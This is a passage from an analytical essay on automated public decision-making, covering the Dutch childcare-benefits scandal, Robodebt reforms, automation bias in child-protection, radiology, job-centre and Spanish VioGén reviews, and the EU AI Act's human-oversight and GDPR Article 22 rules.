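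In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, had already written in an internal memo that the authority had acted wrongly towards the parents in one group investigation and ought to compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo, and Parliament learned of it only in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on more than 200 families from the same investigation and recommended compensation. Unlike the Australian Ombudsman, he publicly identified the injustice, but he could not compel the authority to pay, and it did not compensate the families until years later.

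On 23 October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and ruled that parents who had paid part of their costs could keep a corresponding part of the benefit, and that the authority had to weigh the consequences for the family before recovering money. Parliament had not rewritten the relevant provisions since the Council's earlier rulings, which had held that the law did not allow this leeway.

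A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and it also criticised the administrative courts. The government resigned in January 2021. That November the Council of State acknowledged, in a published review of its own conduct, that it had kept to the strict approach for too long and given parents too little protection. The head of its judicial division apologised. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

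Courts rarely examine their own rulings in this way, and the Council deserves credit for admitting the mistake. But it did so after Parliament had already criticised it, and it both chose the questions and judged the answers. The review can explain how the judges went wrong better than outsiders could, but it is a weaker guarantee that somebody will notice the next mistake.

### Which failures the reforms address

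The Australian Ombudsman did not see the whole problem because officials hid it from him. The Royal Commission recommended that departments have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, that he have a stronger power to demand information, and that departments' legal divisions supervise their responses to him. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says that the government has implemented the recommendations on responses to the Ombudsman and on the budget process, and it considers them sufficient to prevent similar corruption. These changes should make it harder for one official to drop a document from a reply, because a lawyer who knows about the document now has a reason to ask where it went. But giving the Ombudsman false information could already be a crime in 2017, so the new duty will probably change less than the lawyers' supervision.

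Under the budget recommendations, proposals to Cabinet must state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on that question. This addresses the failure of 2015, when good advice existed but ministers did not see it. It would not help if officials deliberately avoided seeking legal advice.

Carney saw the error, but he could not make his ruling apply to anyone else's case. In October 2024 a new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one. It must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and its president can send important cases to a special panel whose decisions guide other members. If these rules had existed in 2017, journalists and lawyers could have read Carney's reasoning within weeks, and recipients could have used it in their own appeals.

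But publication alone doesn't oblige a department to change its practice. In August 2024 the old tribunal's decision in a case called FTXB cast doubt on how Social Services was recalculating a different group of old debts. These involved income apportionment, a way of dividing a person's pay between benefit fortnights when the pay period overlapped them. That October the department announced it would follow its own interpretation of the law instead. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had just finished writing his report on learning from tribunals, and he added a note about this.

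A department may honestly believe that a tribunal has misread the law, and tribunal rulings do not bind it in later cases. But if it can keep its own interpretation indefinitely, the new tribunal has the same weakness as the old one. It would help to require the department to either appeal an important ruling to a court within, say, two months or apply it to everyone in the same position. The department would also have to suspend collection while an appeal was pending. If the tribunal had misread the law, the government would then collect some valid debts late. Under Robodebt, people who in many cases owed nothing bore the cost of the delay.

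The Ombudsman also examined how four large agencies used tribunal decisions. All four shared lessons from the decisions to some extent, but none had published a strategy for doing so, and some relied mostly on their in-house lawyers. He recommended quarterly reports to senior executives on how often the tribunal overturned the agency's decisions and why. Such reports would make it harder for a head of reviews to miss an important ruling.

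The Council of State had all the power that Carney lacked, but used it to support the authority. Better access to information or more judges would not have fixed that, so Dutch reforms have tried to change how judges reason. Parliament amended the benefits law in 2020 to let the authority reduce disproportionate recoveries. In February 2022 the Council announced that it would examine more closely whether a government measure is suitable, necessary and fair to the person it affects. These changes address judges' deference directly, but the Dutch constitution still forbids judges to strike down an act of Parliament as unconstitutional. If a future law clearly requires a cruel result, a judge will have less room to avoid it than the Council turned out to have in 2019. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind to People and the Law* (2024), warned that a similar scandal could happen again.

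Both governments could have found the faults before anybody received a demand for money. Anyone who could read the averaging rule and knew that people change jobs could have seen the problem, without expertise in machine learning. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that the government consider setting up a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. In 2023, the Netherlands gave its data protection authority the job of coordinating the supervision of algorithms. Australia has moved more slowly. When the anti-corruption commission first declined to investigate, in 2024, IDM noted that the proposed audit body did not exist. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, was still calling for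 stronger regulation of automated decisions.

*Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says that the Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. The Royal Commission counts 57. The government's total omits a recommendation to repeal the section of the freedom-of-information law that exempts Cabinet documents, such as the 2015 proposal that hid the averaging.

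## When officials and doctors may overrule the machine

The manual step an Australian minister added to Robodebt was of little use because officials could check the sum but not change the method. Many other systems let a reviewer override the software's recommendation. Lawmakers put a good deal of trust in this power, and the European Union has made human oversight a legal duty. But reviewers can miss the software's mistakes and can also override correct recommendations.

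### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

When someone calls the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a staff member decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing staff a risk score from 1 to 20. A statistical model calculated it from public records, such as the family's earlier contact with child welfare, criminal history and use of public benefits. The model estimated the chance that each child would be reported again and the chance that the county would remove the child from home. Staff saw the highest score for any child on the call. If the score for removal was 18 or more, they needed a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation.

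The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros for facts that were in the records, so staff had seen scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had decided. Their data covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017 on which staff had a real choice.

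Staff often acted as if they had seen the true score rather than the one displayed. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the true score was higher and about 30% when it was not. The results suggest that they chose well, since the county opened a case in more than half of the investigations where the displayed score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that band. Staff also overrode many of the software's strongest recommendations, investigating only 66% of the calls it marked for mandatory investigation and 57% of those it marked by mistake.

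People who never looked at the score would have produced a similar pattern, since they would have learned much the same from the call and the records as from a correct score. But staff did change their behaviour when the tool arrived. The overall share of calls they sent for investigation stayed at about 45%, probably because the county was already investigating as many as it could, but the share rose from 58% to 71% for calls that the recalculated scores placed in the mandatory group.

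The evidence has some weak points. Staff still investigated most of the calls that the software had wrongly marked as mandatory, and below the highest scores they showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high. Most of the errors were small. The recalculated score is only an estimate, and it sometimes reflected facts about the family that had changed since the call.

The staff also had advantages that many reviewers lack. They knew what the caller had said, could open the records that the software had misread, and had learned the job before there was a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this helped, and they ask whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well.

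### Radiologists who followed false suggestions

Doctors resisted much less in an experiment with mammograms. For *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists assigned each image a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggested category was right for all of the first ten images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

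| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images that the AI system had labelled wrongly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions that these figures do not transfer directly to practice because the system was simulated. The simulation also means that the result does not depend on how good AI was in 2023.

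AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a newer experiment, led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, that used a commercial program. Ten doctors read 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with the program, which marked suspicious areas. For cancers that the program had missed, the doctors' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they also examined these images slightly less.

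False alarms did not have this effect. When the program marked a healthy breast as suspicious, readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases, up from 21% without its help. The program displayed a suspicion score with each mark, and a low score may have reassured them. A missed cancer had no mark or score, and readers seem to have taken that as a sign that nothing was wrong. The study was a small pilot in which the program was wrong about 28 of the 60 cases, so it cannot show whether the program helps or harms in ordinary screening.

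Less experienced doctors may find false alarms harder to dismiss. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans with and without AI. For scans where the AI marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both times.

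Doctors also follow bad advice from language models. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI, six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. Doctors who received sound advice on every case scored 84.9% on average, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%. The training may have reduced the effect of the bad advice but did not eliminate it, and the experiment had no untrained group for comparison.

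### Job centres in Poland, police stations in Spain

Outside experiments, the usual evidence that reviewers defer to software is that they rarely override it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* reports that 2% were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III, which gave access to very little help. Answers to the interview questions came from fixed lists, so a person's main obstacle to finding work, for example, had to be one of 22 options. Staff could change the profile but did so in fewer than 1% of cases.

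Clerks may have accepted the system's profiles partly because there was little help to offer, and not only out of deference. Job centres were short of staff and money, and in 2011 fewer than 13 in every 100 registered unemployed people had received a place on a programme such as training or subsidised work. Moving somebody to a better profile might only have let them apply for help that didn't exist. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the government gave up the system after criticism from campaigners, judges and a human rights watchdog.

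In Spain, an override can affect whether a woman gets police protection. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer answers 35 yes-or-no questions, and software called VioGén adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels. The Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) reports more than 7.1 million assessments since July 2007, or about 1,100 a day. Each level has mandatory protection measures. For women at higher risk, these can include regular patrols near their home and monitoring of the abuser.

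Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports, citing a 2014 source, that officers kept the software's risk level in 95% of cases. The New York Times later found about the same share, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Officers could raise the level but not lower it, a rule that Martínez, García and colleagues also describe for the version in use until 2024. A score that was too high therefore had to stand until the next assessment.

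The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes how Lobna Hemid went to the police in Madrid in 2022. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband, whom the police had held overnight, killed her seven weeks later. Under the schedule Eticas describes, police routinely reassessed low-risk cases only every 60 days, so the first rating could determine a woman's protection for that long.

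A death like this shows that a low score can be terribly wrong, but not how often. In March 2026 the Comunidad de Madrid (2026), the regional government and a political opponent of the national one, demanded a review of the system because VioGén had rated three of the last four women killed in the region as low risk. But about 85% of women with active cases have scores that indicate little risk. Suppose that, among 100,000 women, one in 10,000 of the 85,000 with low scores is killed, and five in 10,000 of the other 15,000. The score would then separate the groups well, yet more than half of the women killed would have had low scores.

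Eticas reports that VioGén's designers set the score thresholds partly to match the number of women at each level to the protection available. An officer who raises one woman's level may therefore draw on patrols that another woman needs, which is a reason for restraint whether or not the officer trusts the software.

VioGén-2 replaced the old version on 30 June 2025. Sanz Gallardo argues in *AI that suggests solutions* (2026) that its recommendations can still be binding in practice. Officers tend to keep their own estimate close to the first figure they see, standard procedures encourage them to accept it, and they cannot see how the software reached it.

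### What an override rate leaves out

Eticas concludes from the 95% figure that officers are delegating their judgement to the software. They may be, but the figure does not prove it, because a perfect reviewer would also accept 95% of the recommendations if the software were right 95% of the time. In the following invented example, two offices have the same override rate.

| | Office A | Office B |
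|---|---|---|
| Decisions by software | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong before review | 600 | 2,000 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 480 | 100 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 20 | 400 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong after review | 140 | 2,300 |

Reviewers at office A find most of the errors. Those at office B override one in twenty decisions whether the software was right or wrong, which is no better than choosing at random, and their changes add more errors than they remove. As with overturn rates, telling the offices apart requires a random sample that includes decisions nobody changed.

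Experiments can have a similar problem. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee radiologists, counted an answer as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, but a trainee might have made the same mistake alone. Chen's study handles this better because its unaided readings show how many of the cancers the doctors could find on their own.

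### When review makes decisions worse

Three quantities determine whether review reduces the number of errors. Let e be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, d the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and f the share of right decisions that they spoil. Out of N decisions, reviewers remove N × e × d errors and add N × (1 − e) × f. Review therefore helps only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f

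Suppose the software makes 10,000 decisions, 1% of them wrong, and reviewers spend half an hour on each. If they correct 30% of the wrong decisions and wrongly overturn 2% of the right ones, they remove 30 errors and add 198. After 5,000 hours of review, the number of errors would have risen from 100 to 268.

These reviewers would add more errors than they removed if they overturned more than one in 330 of the software's correct decisions. If the software's error rate fell to 0.5%, the limit would be about one in 660. Reviewers who improved an old system's decisions may therefore make its successor's decisions worse, even if they review just as well as before.

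The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but often they are not. In the example, review would still be worthwhile if the good done by correcting an error were more than 6.6 times the harm done by overturning a right decision. That could easily be true for VioGén, where a score that is too low may lead to a death, while one that is too high takes up some police time. It is less likely to be true for job-centre profiles.

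The mammography experiment gives a rough indication of whether real reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. A very experienced radiologist corrected about 5.5 of the 12 wrong suggestions and departed from about 5 of the 28 right ones, a tiny gain. An inexperienced radiologist corrected about 2.4 wrong suggestions and departed from about 5.7 right ones. The counts for right suggestions assume that the experiment's percentages apply to the 28 images in the main set that had one. Many of these disagreements may not have mattered to a patient, since neighbouring BI-RADS categories can lead to the same treatment. The AI's error rate was also unusually high, at 30%, so reviewers had far more to correct than they would with a good product.

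An office can improve the balance by reviewing only doubtful cases. Suppose the office in the first example can pick out 1,000 decisions that contain 80 of the 100 errors. The same reviewers would correct 24 errors and wrongly overturn about 18 correct decisions, in 500 hours instead of 5,000. The other 20 errors would go unreviewed, so people would still need a way to appeal.

### Workload, blame, skill and trust

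The values of d and f depend on working conditions as much as on the reviewer. People rely more heavily on software under time pressure, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise. Eticas cites a researcher who observed the same among Spanish police when the pandemic increased their workload. When a review is as short as the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each refusal, d and f are both close to zero, so the review has almost no effect.

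The prospect of blame can make reviewers more careful. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people defer less when they have to answer to others for their decisions. But blame may fall unevenly. If a child dies, an official who overrode a high risk score will look reckless, while one who accepted a low score can blame the software. Fear of blame could then raise f for one kind of decision while lowering d for another. De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe a Maryland study in which officials' mistakes had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were too lenient for violent offenders, but to discount those that were too harsh.

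The mammogram and aneurysm experiments both suggest that expertise raises d, but doctors may lose expertise by relying on AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after. This was not a randomised trial, so the patients or the workload may also have changed. If the cause was loss of skill, an organisation that measures its reviewers soon after introducing a system will overestimate how well they can correct it later.

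A system's past reliability affects both d and f. People who repeatedly see software make the same mistake rely on it less. That helps them correct its errors, but it can also make them reject sound advice, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. After a long run of right answers, people rely on the software more, and rare errors are hard to notice in any case. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff search for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. So when e falls, d is likely to fall too, and both changes make the condition for useful review harder to meet.

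### Bias that a single case does not reveal

Reviewers may follow advice selectively, accepting it when it fits what they already believe. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants decided what to do about an employee after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. The first experiment, with 605 people, did not find that participants were more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second, with 904, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the employee's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

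The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no special deference to the algorithm, but it did not find the effect of stereotypes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare-benefits affair, then fresh in the news, had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not last. The lack of general deference seems to conflict with the mammography results, but the studies measured different things. A radiologist can follow a wrong suggestion from an AI system without trusting it any more than a colleague's.

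Discrimination is particularly hard for reviewers to correct. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni et al., 2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from AI. Some received advice from an ordinary system that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in decisions, but participants' own prejudices still affected them.

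In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that staff need guidance on when to override. But guidance may not be enough for reviewers who see one application at a time. A recommendation to reject one woman can look reasonable, and the bias appears only when someone with access to all the decisions, such as an auditor, compares the results for many men and women.

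Overrides can introduce bias. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) discusses a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges used their discretion differently for defendants of different races with identical risk scores. The state counted how often judges followed the recommendations but did not make them record their reasons in a form that others could assess. Economists found the pattern only later, when they analysed the sentences together. In Allegheny County, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that staff followed the score less readily for one race or for richer neighbourhoods.

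### How to make reviewers more reliable

The simplest safeguard, warning reviewers that the software can be wrong, has a poor record. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which doctors followed incorrect AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. In a press release from RSNA, the North American radiologists' society, Dratsch suggests showing how probable each of the system's answers is. That may help with false alarms, but it would not have helped with the cancers that the commercial program missed in Chen's study, because the program showed a score only for areas it had marked.

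Asking reviewers to decide before they see the recommendation should protect their judgement better. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other "cognitive forcing" designs, such as making people wait for the AI's answer. In their experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. But people liked the most effective designs least, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others. The experiment used an everyday task about the nutrients in meals, so officials with a queue of files may behave differently.

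If reviewers record a judgement before they see the AI's, an organisation can also see what the AI changed. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then reconsidered their ratings with AI. When they changed a rating, they sometimes said that the AI had drawn their attention to something they had missed, and sometimes that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. An organisation could look separately at the changes that reviewers can support with something in the image or the file.

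The drawback is that a reviewer who must decide every case independently saves little time by using the software. Where that takes too long, an office could have reviewers decide a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendation, and use those decisions to estimate what they would do without it in general.

Independent evidence is probably the best-supported remedy for real officials, since the Allegheny staff could hear about the family from the caller and read the records themselves, but the county did not vary their access, so its results cannot show how much this contributed. Explanations from the system are a poor substitute. Lumbroso reviews experiments in which explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong recommendations. People got better at telling the two apart when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency. For a benefits decision, a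 link to the payslip would therefore be more useful than a paragraph explaining why the software chose a figure.

The person affected may have evidence too. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that work on human oversight usually focuses on the professional and neglects the person subject to the decision. A woman who could see the officer's 35 answers might notice that one was wrong.

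Feedback could teach reviewers which of their overrides were mistakes, but many reviewers never get it. Allegheny County learns much less about the families it doesn't investigate than about those it does. In Spain, if a woman with a high score comes to no harm, the score may have been wrong or the patrols may have protected her. Doctors are more likely to learn of their mistakes, because a cancer they missed will often appear at a later examination. Where outcomes don't show whether an override was right, an office can have experienced colleagues decide a sample of the cases again and discuss any differences with the reviewer.

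Planting errors gives reviewers quicker feedback. Airport scanners already insert fake weapons into images of real luggage and immediately show operators whether they spotted the fakes. The Wolfe experiment suggests that planted cases may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. An office that does this with decisions about people must remove the planted cases before they take effect. It must also make them resemble the software's real mistakes, or reviewers will learn to spot only the planted ones.

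A hundred planted errors would measure d to within about nine percentage points if reviewers catch around 30% of them. They would not measure f, which an office can study by having a panel re-examine some of the overrides. In the example with 10,000 decisions, reviewers made 228 overrides, of which 198 were wrong. A panel that reread a random 50 of the 228 would find about 43 mistakes. At half an hour each, the review would take only 25 hours.

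## The European Union's legal duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of many systems. The articles that create this duty describe what overseers must be able to do, but not how often they must succeed. They also do not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch, which an office can do by planting errors among its cases. An older data protection law already restricts decisions that software makes alone.

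### What the provider and the user organisation must do

The AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that some of these are stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Others are part of products that EU safety law already regulates.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the official text as amended in July 2026. Its duties fall mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build in safeguards, specify measures for the user organisation to carry out, or do both.

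Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to ignore or reverse that output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and alert the provider and the authorities.

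Neither article sets a minimum time for a review, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. If a provider specified that a qualified person should check every recommendation, the deployer could allow ten minutes for each check or ten seconds. A regulator might object that ten seconds is not "necessary support", but could not cite a minimum figure from the text.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that recognises faces at a distance. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose the software produces 100 false matches. Ten are such close lookalikes that every reviewer accepts them, and each reviewer wrongly accepts one in nine of the other 90. One reviewer would confirm 20 false matches, while two working independently would both confirm about 11. The second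 check would prevent nearly half of the mistakes, but none involving the lookalikes.

The two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception may remove the second check where people need it most.

None of these duties applied yet in October 2026. Those for stand-alone systems were due to start that August, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Some systems on the market before then will have a further grace period.

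### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The person must then be able to obtain human intervention, present their point of view and contest the decision.

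An organisation might hope to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. A German case limited one version of this defence. SCHUFA, a credit agency, gives lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

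In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that a credit agency's score could itself be a decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not owe the applicant an explanation, and the bank could not give one because it generally did not know how the agency had calculated the score. So where a lender draws strongly on a score, producing it is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, and the agency owes the person "meaningful information about the logic involved".

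Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the first time the court had interpreted Article 22. The court's test concerns how much a score influences the outcome, so even a very accurate score can count as a decision. That seems right, since a person needs an explanation to find out whether the score was accurate in her case.

The ruling does not settle how Article 22 applies to an official who almost always follows their own office's software. Such an official may be able to open the file and see how the software reached its result, which SCHUFA's customers could not do. The court also gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) says that most uses of AI probably fall outside Article 22 because a human takes some part in them. If so, adding a reviewer who contributes very little could leave the person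 affected with fewer rights than a fully automatic decision would.

### Green's case against the duty

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty of them restricted decisions made solely by software, as Article 22 does, and fourteen emphasised human discretion. The other seven, including the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, called for "meaningful" oversight or warned against superficial review. Green argues that all 41 assume that people can correct an algorithm's mistakes, and that most of the evidence contradicts this.

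One reason is that the task is harder than it looks. Offices adopt software because they expect it to predict better than their staff, and then ask them to judge when it is wrong. Spotting the software's errors can be harder than making the prediction unaided, especially if nobody can see how the software reached its result. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983.

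The goals can also conflict. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that never does is useless. A court could answer that a score may make the difference in a close case when weighed with other factors, but it would then have to accept that some defendants receive a different sentence because of the software.

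Green also objects that the promise of human review makes bad systems acceptable. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for precision, but when critics attacked it, the service called the result a mere "second opinion" for staff to review. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers who relied on the match deserved criticism, but they had not chosen the software.

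If a system needs frequent overrides to be safe, Green wants the agency to improve it or stop using it. Green therefore demands public approval before use, which puts the burden of proof on the agency.

Green's proposal would have been a good test for Robodebt, whose method no reviewer could have repaired. But a Cabinet committee approved Robodebt after officials had hidden the averaging, and a public review could be misled in the same way. The proposal also requires people with the time and expertise to read the evidence, and elected representatives may approve an unfair system because it saves money.

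### Can better conditions make oversight work?

Article 14 of the AI Act treats human oversight as a way to reduce risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, so defenders of the duty can point out that the Act does not rely on oversight alone. They can also argue that reviewers often fail because their working conditions are bad. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work by Sterz and others, who hold that effective overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, the motivation to do the job properly, and control over their own actions, which exhaustion can take away.

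Articles 14 and 26 cover the first two conditions fairly well by requiring that overseers have the power to override the system, information from its provider, and training. They address fatigue and motivation much less, though a regulator could read "necessary support" broadly enough to include them.

Faas and colleagues ran four workshops in which small groups oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or focus on borderline grades. The workshops collected participants' experiences and ideas, so they do not show that these approaches catch more errors. They suggest, however, that overseers need a say in which cases to examine, as well as the ability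 to change the result.

Even good conditions may not make a human reviewer worthwhile. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations fell short of that standard where the AI outperformed the people and exceeded it where the AI did not. The standard is demanding, because a pair can do worse than the software and still better than an unaided official. Still, the finding fits the earlier arithmetic, in which better software leaves reviewers less room for their own mistakes.

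### Testing the law's assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) examines common beliefs about oversight. The paper's cases are relevant to several abilities that Article 14 lists, though it does not interpret the law.

Under Article 14, overseers are expected to interpret the system's output. Explanations meant to help them can also make a mistake more convincing. In an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations with simple explanations made the clinicians' choices less accurate.

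Staff may be unable to use their formal power to override a system. At the Polish job centres where staff changed fewer than 1% of profiles, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Article 26's requirement of "authority" would help here if regulators asked staff what happens to colleagues who disagree with the software, rather than just reading their job descriptions.

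A stop button helps only if somebody is paying attention. People are bad at watching for rare failures, and a clearer button would not make them better at it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. She was at fault, but US accident investigators also found that Uber had not done enough to keep its drivers attentive.

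Awareness of automation bias is the least demanding item on Article 14's list, because a reviewer can know about the bias and still defer to the system. The EDPS recommends showing trainees cases where the system was wrong, and cites research in which this reduced deference. Green agrees that training can help but cites evidence that it does not eliminate the problem.

The EDPS chose its cases to illustrate failures, so they show that each assumption can be false, but not how often it is. Its conclusion is similar to Green's. It wants institutional review before use, such as public evaluation and approval, and says that organisations should not try to fix fundamentally flawed systems, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, by adding human oversight. It also suggests that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it made the decisions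 alone.

### Laux's institutionalised distrust

Legal scholar Johann Laux asks who should check the human overseers. He draws on the democratic theory that people can trust a government more when its institutions are built to withstand officials' mistakes and self-interest. The EDPS describes the six principles he derives from this idea.

Organisations would have to justify each system in a detailed report. Overseers such as auditors and review panels would serve limited terms or rotate. Several people or bodies would share decisions, and each body would have a narrow mandate. People harmed by a decision could go to court. Organisations would also publish how their oversight works, how it performed in tests, and whether the overseers themselves use AI.

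Earlier cases show that some of these principles have drawbacks. Rotation prevents overseers from growing too close to an organisation, but it also removes experienced people, and the most experienced radiologists were the best at resisting wrong suggestions. A narrow mandate stops one body from gaining too much power, but it can also limit what that body can correct. Australia's tribunal could cancel individual debts but could not stop the method that produced them. Sharing decisions helps less when the reviewers share a prejudice. The EDPS cites a study indicating that institutionalised distrust may fail in an organisation whose norms are already biased.

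Publishing test results is probably the most useful of Laux's six principles, because it lets outsiders judge the overseers without adding another permanent layer of supervision. Access to the courts provides a final overseer, as it did for Robodebt, but only after somebody brings a suitable case. Laux says his principles would not make AI systems risk-free.

### Who will enforce the duty

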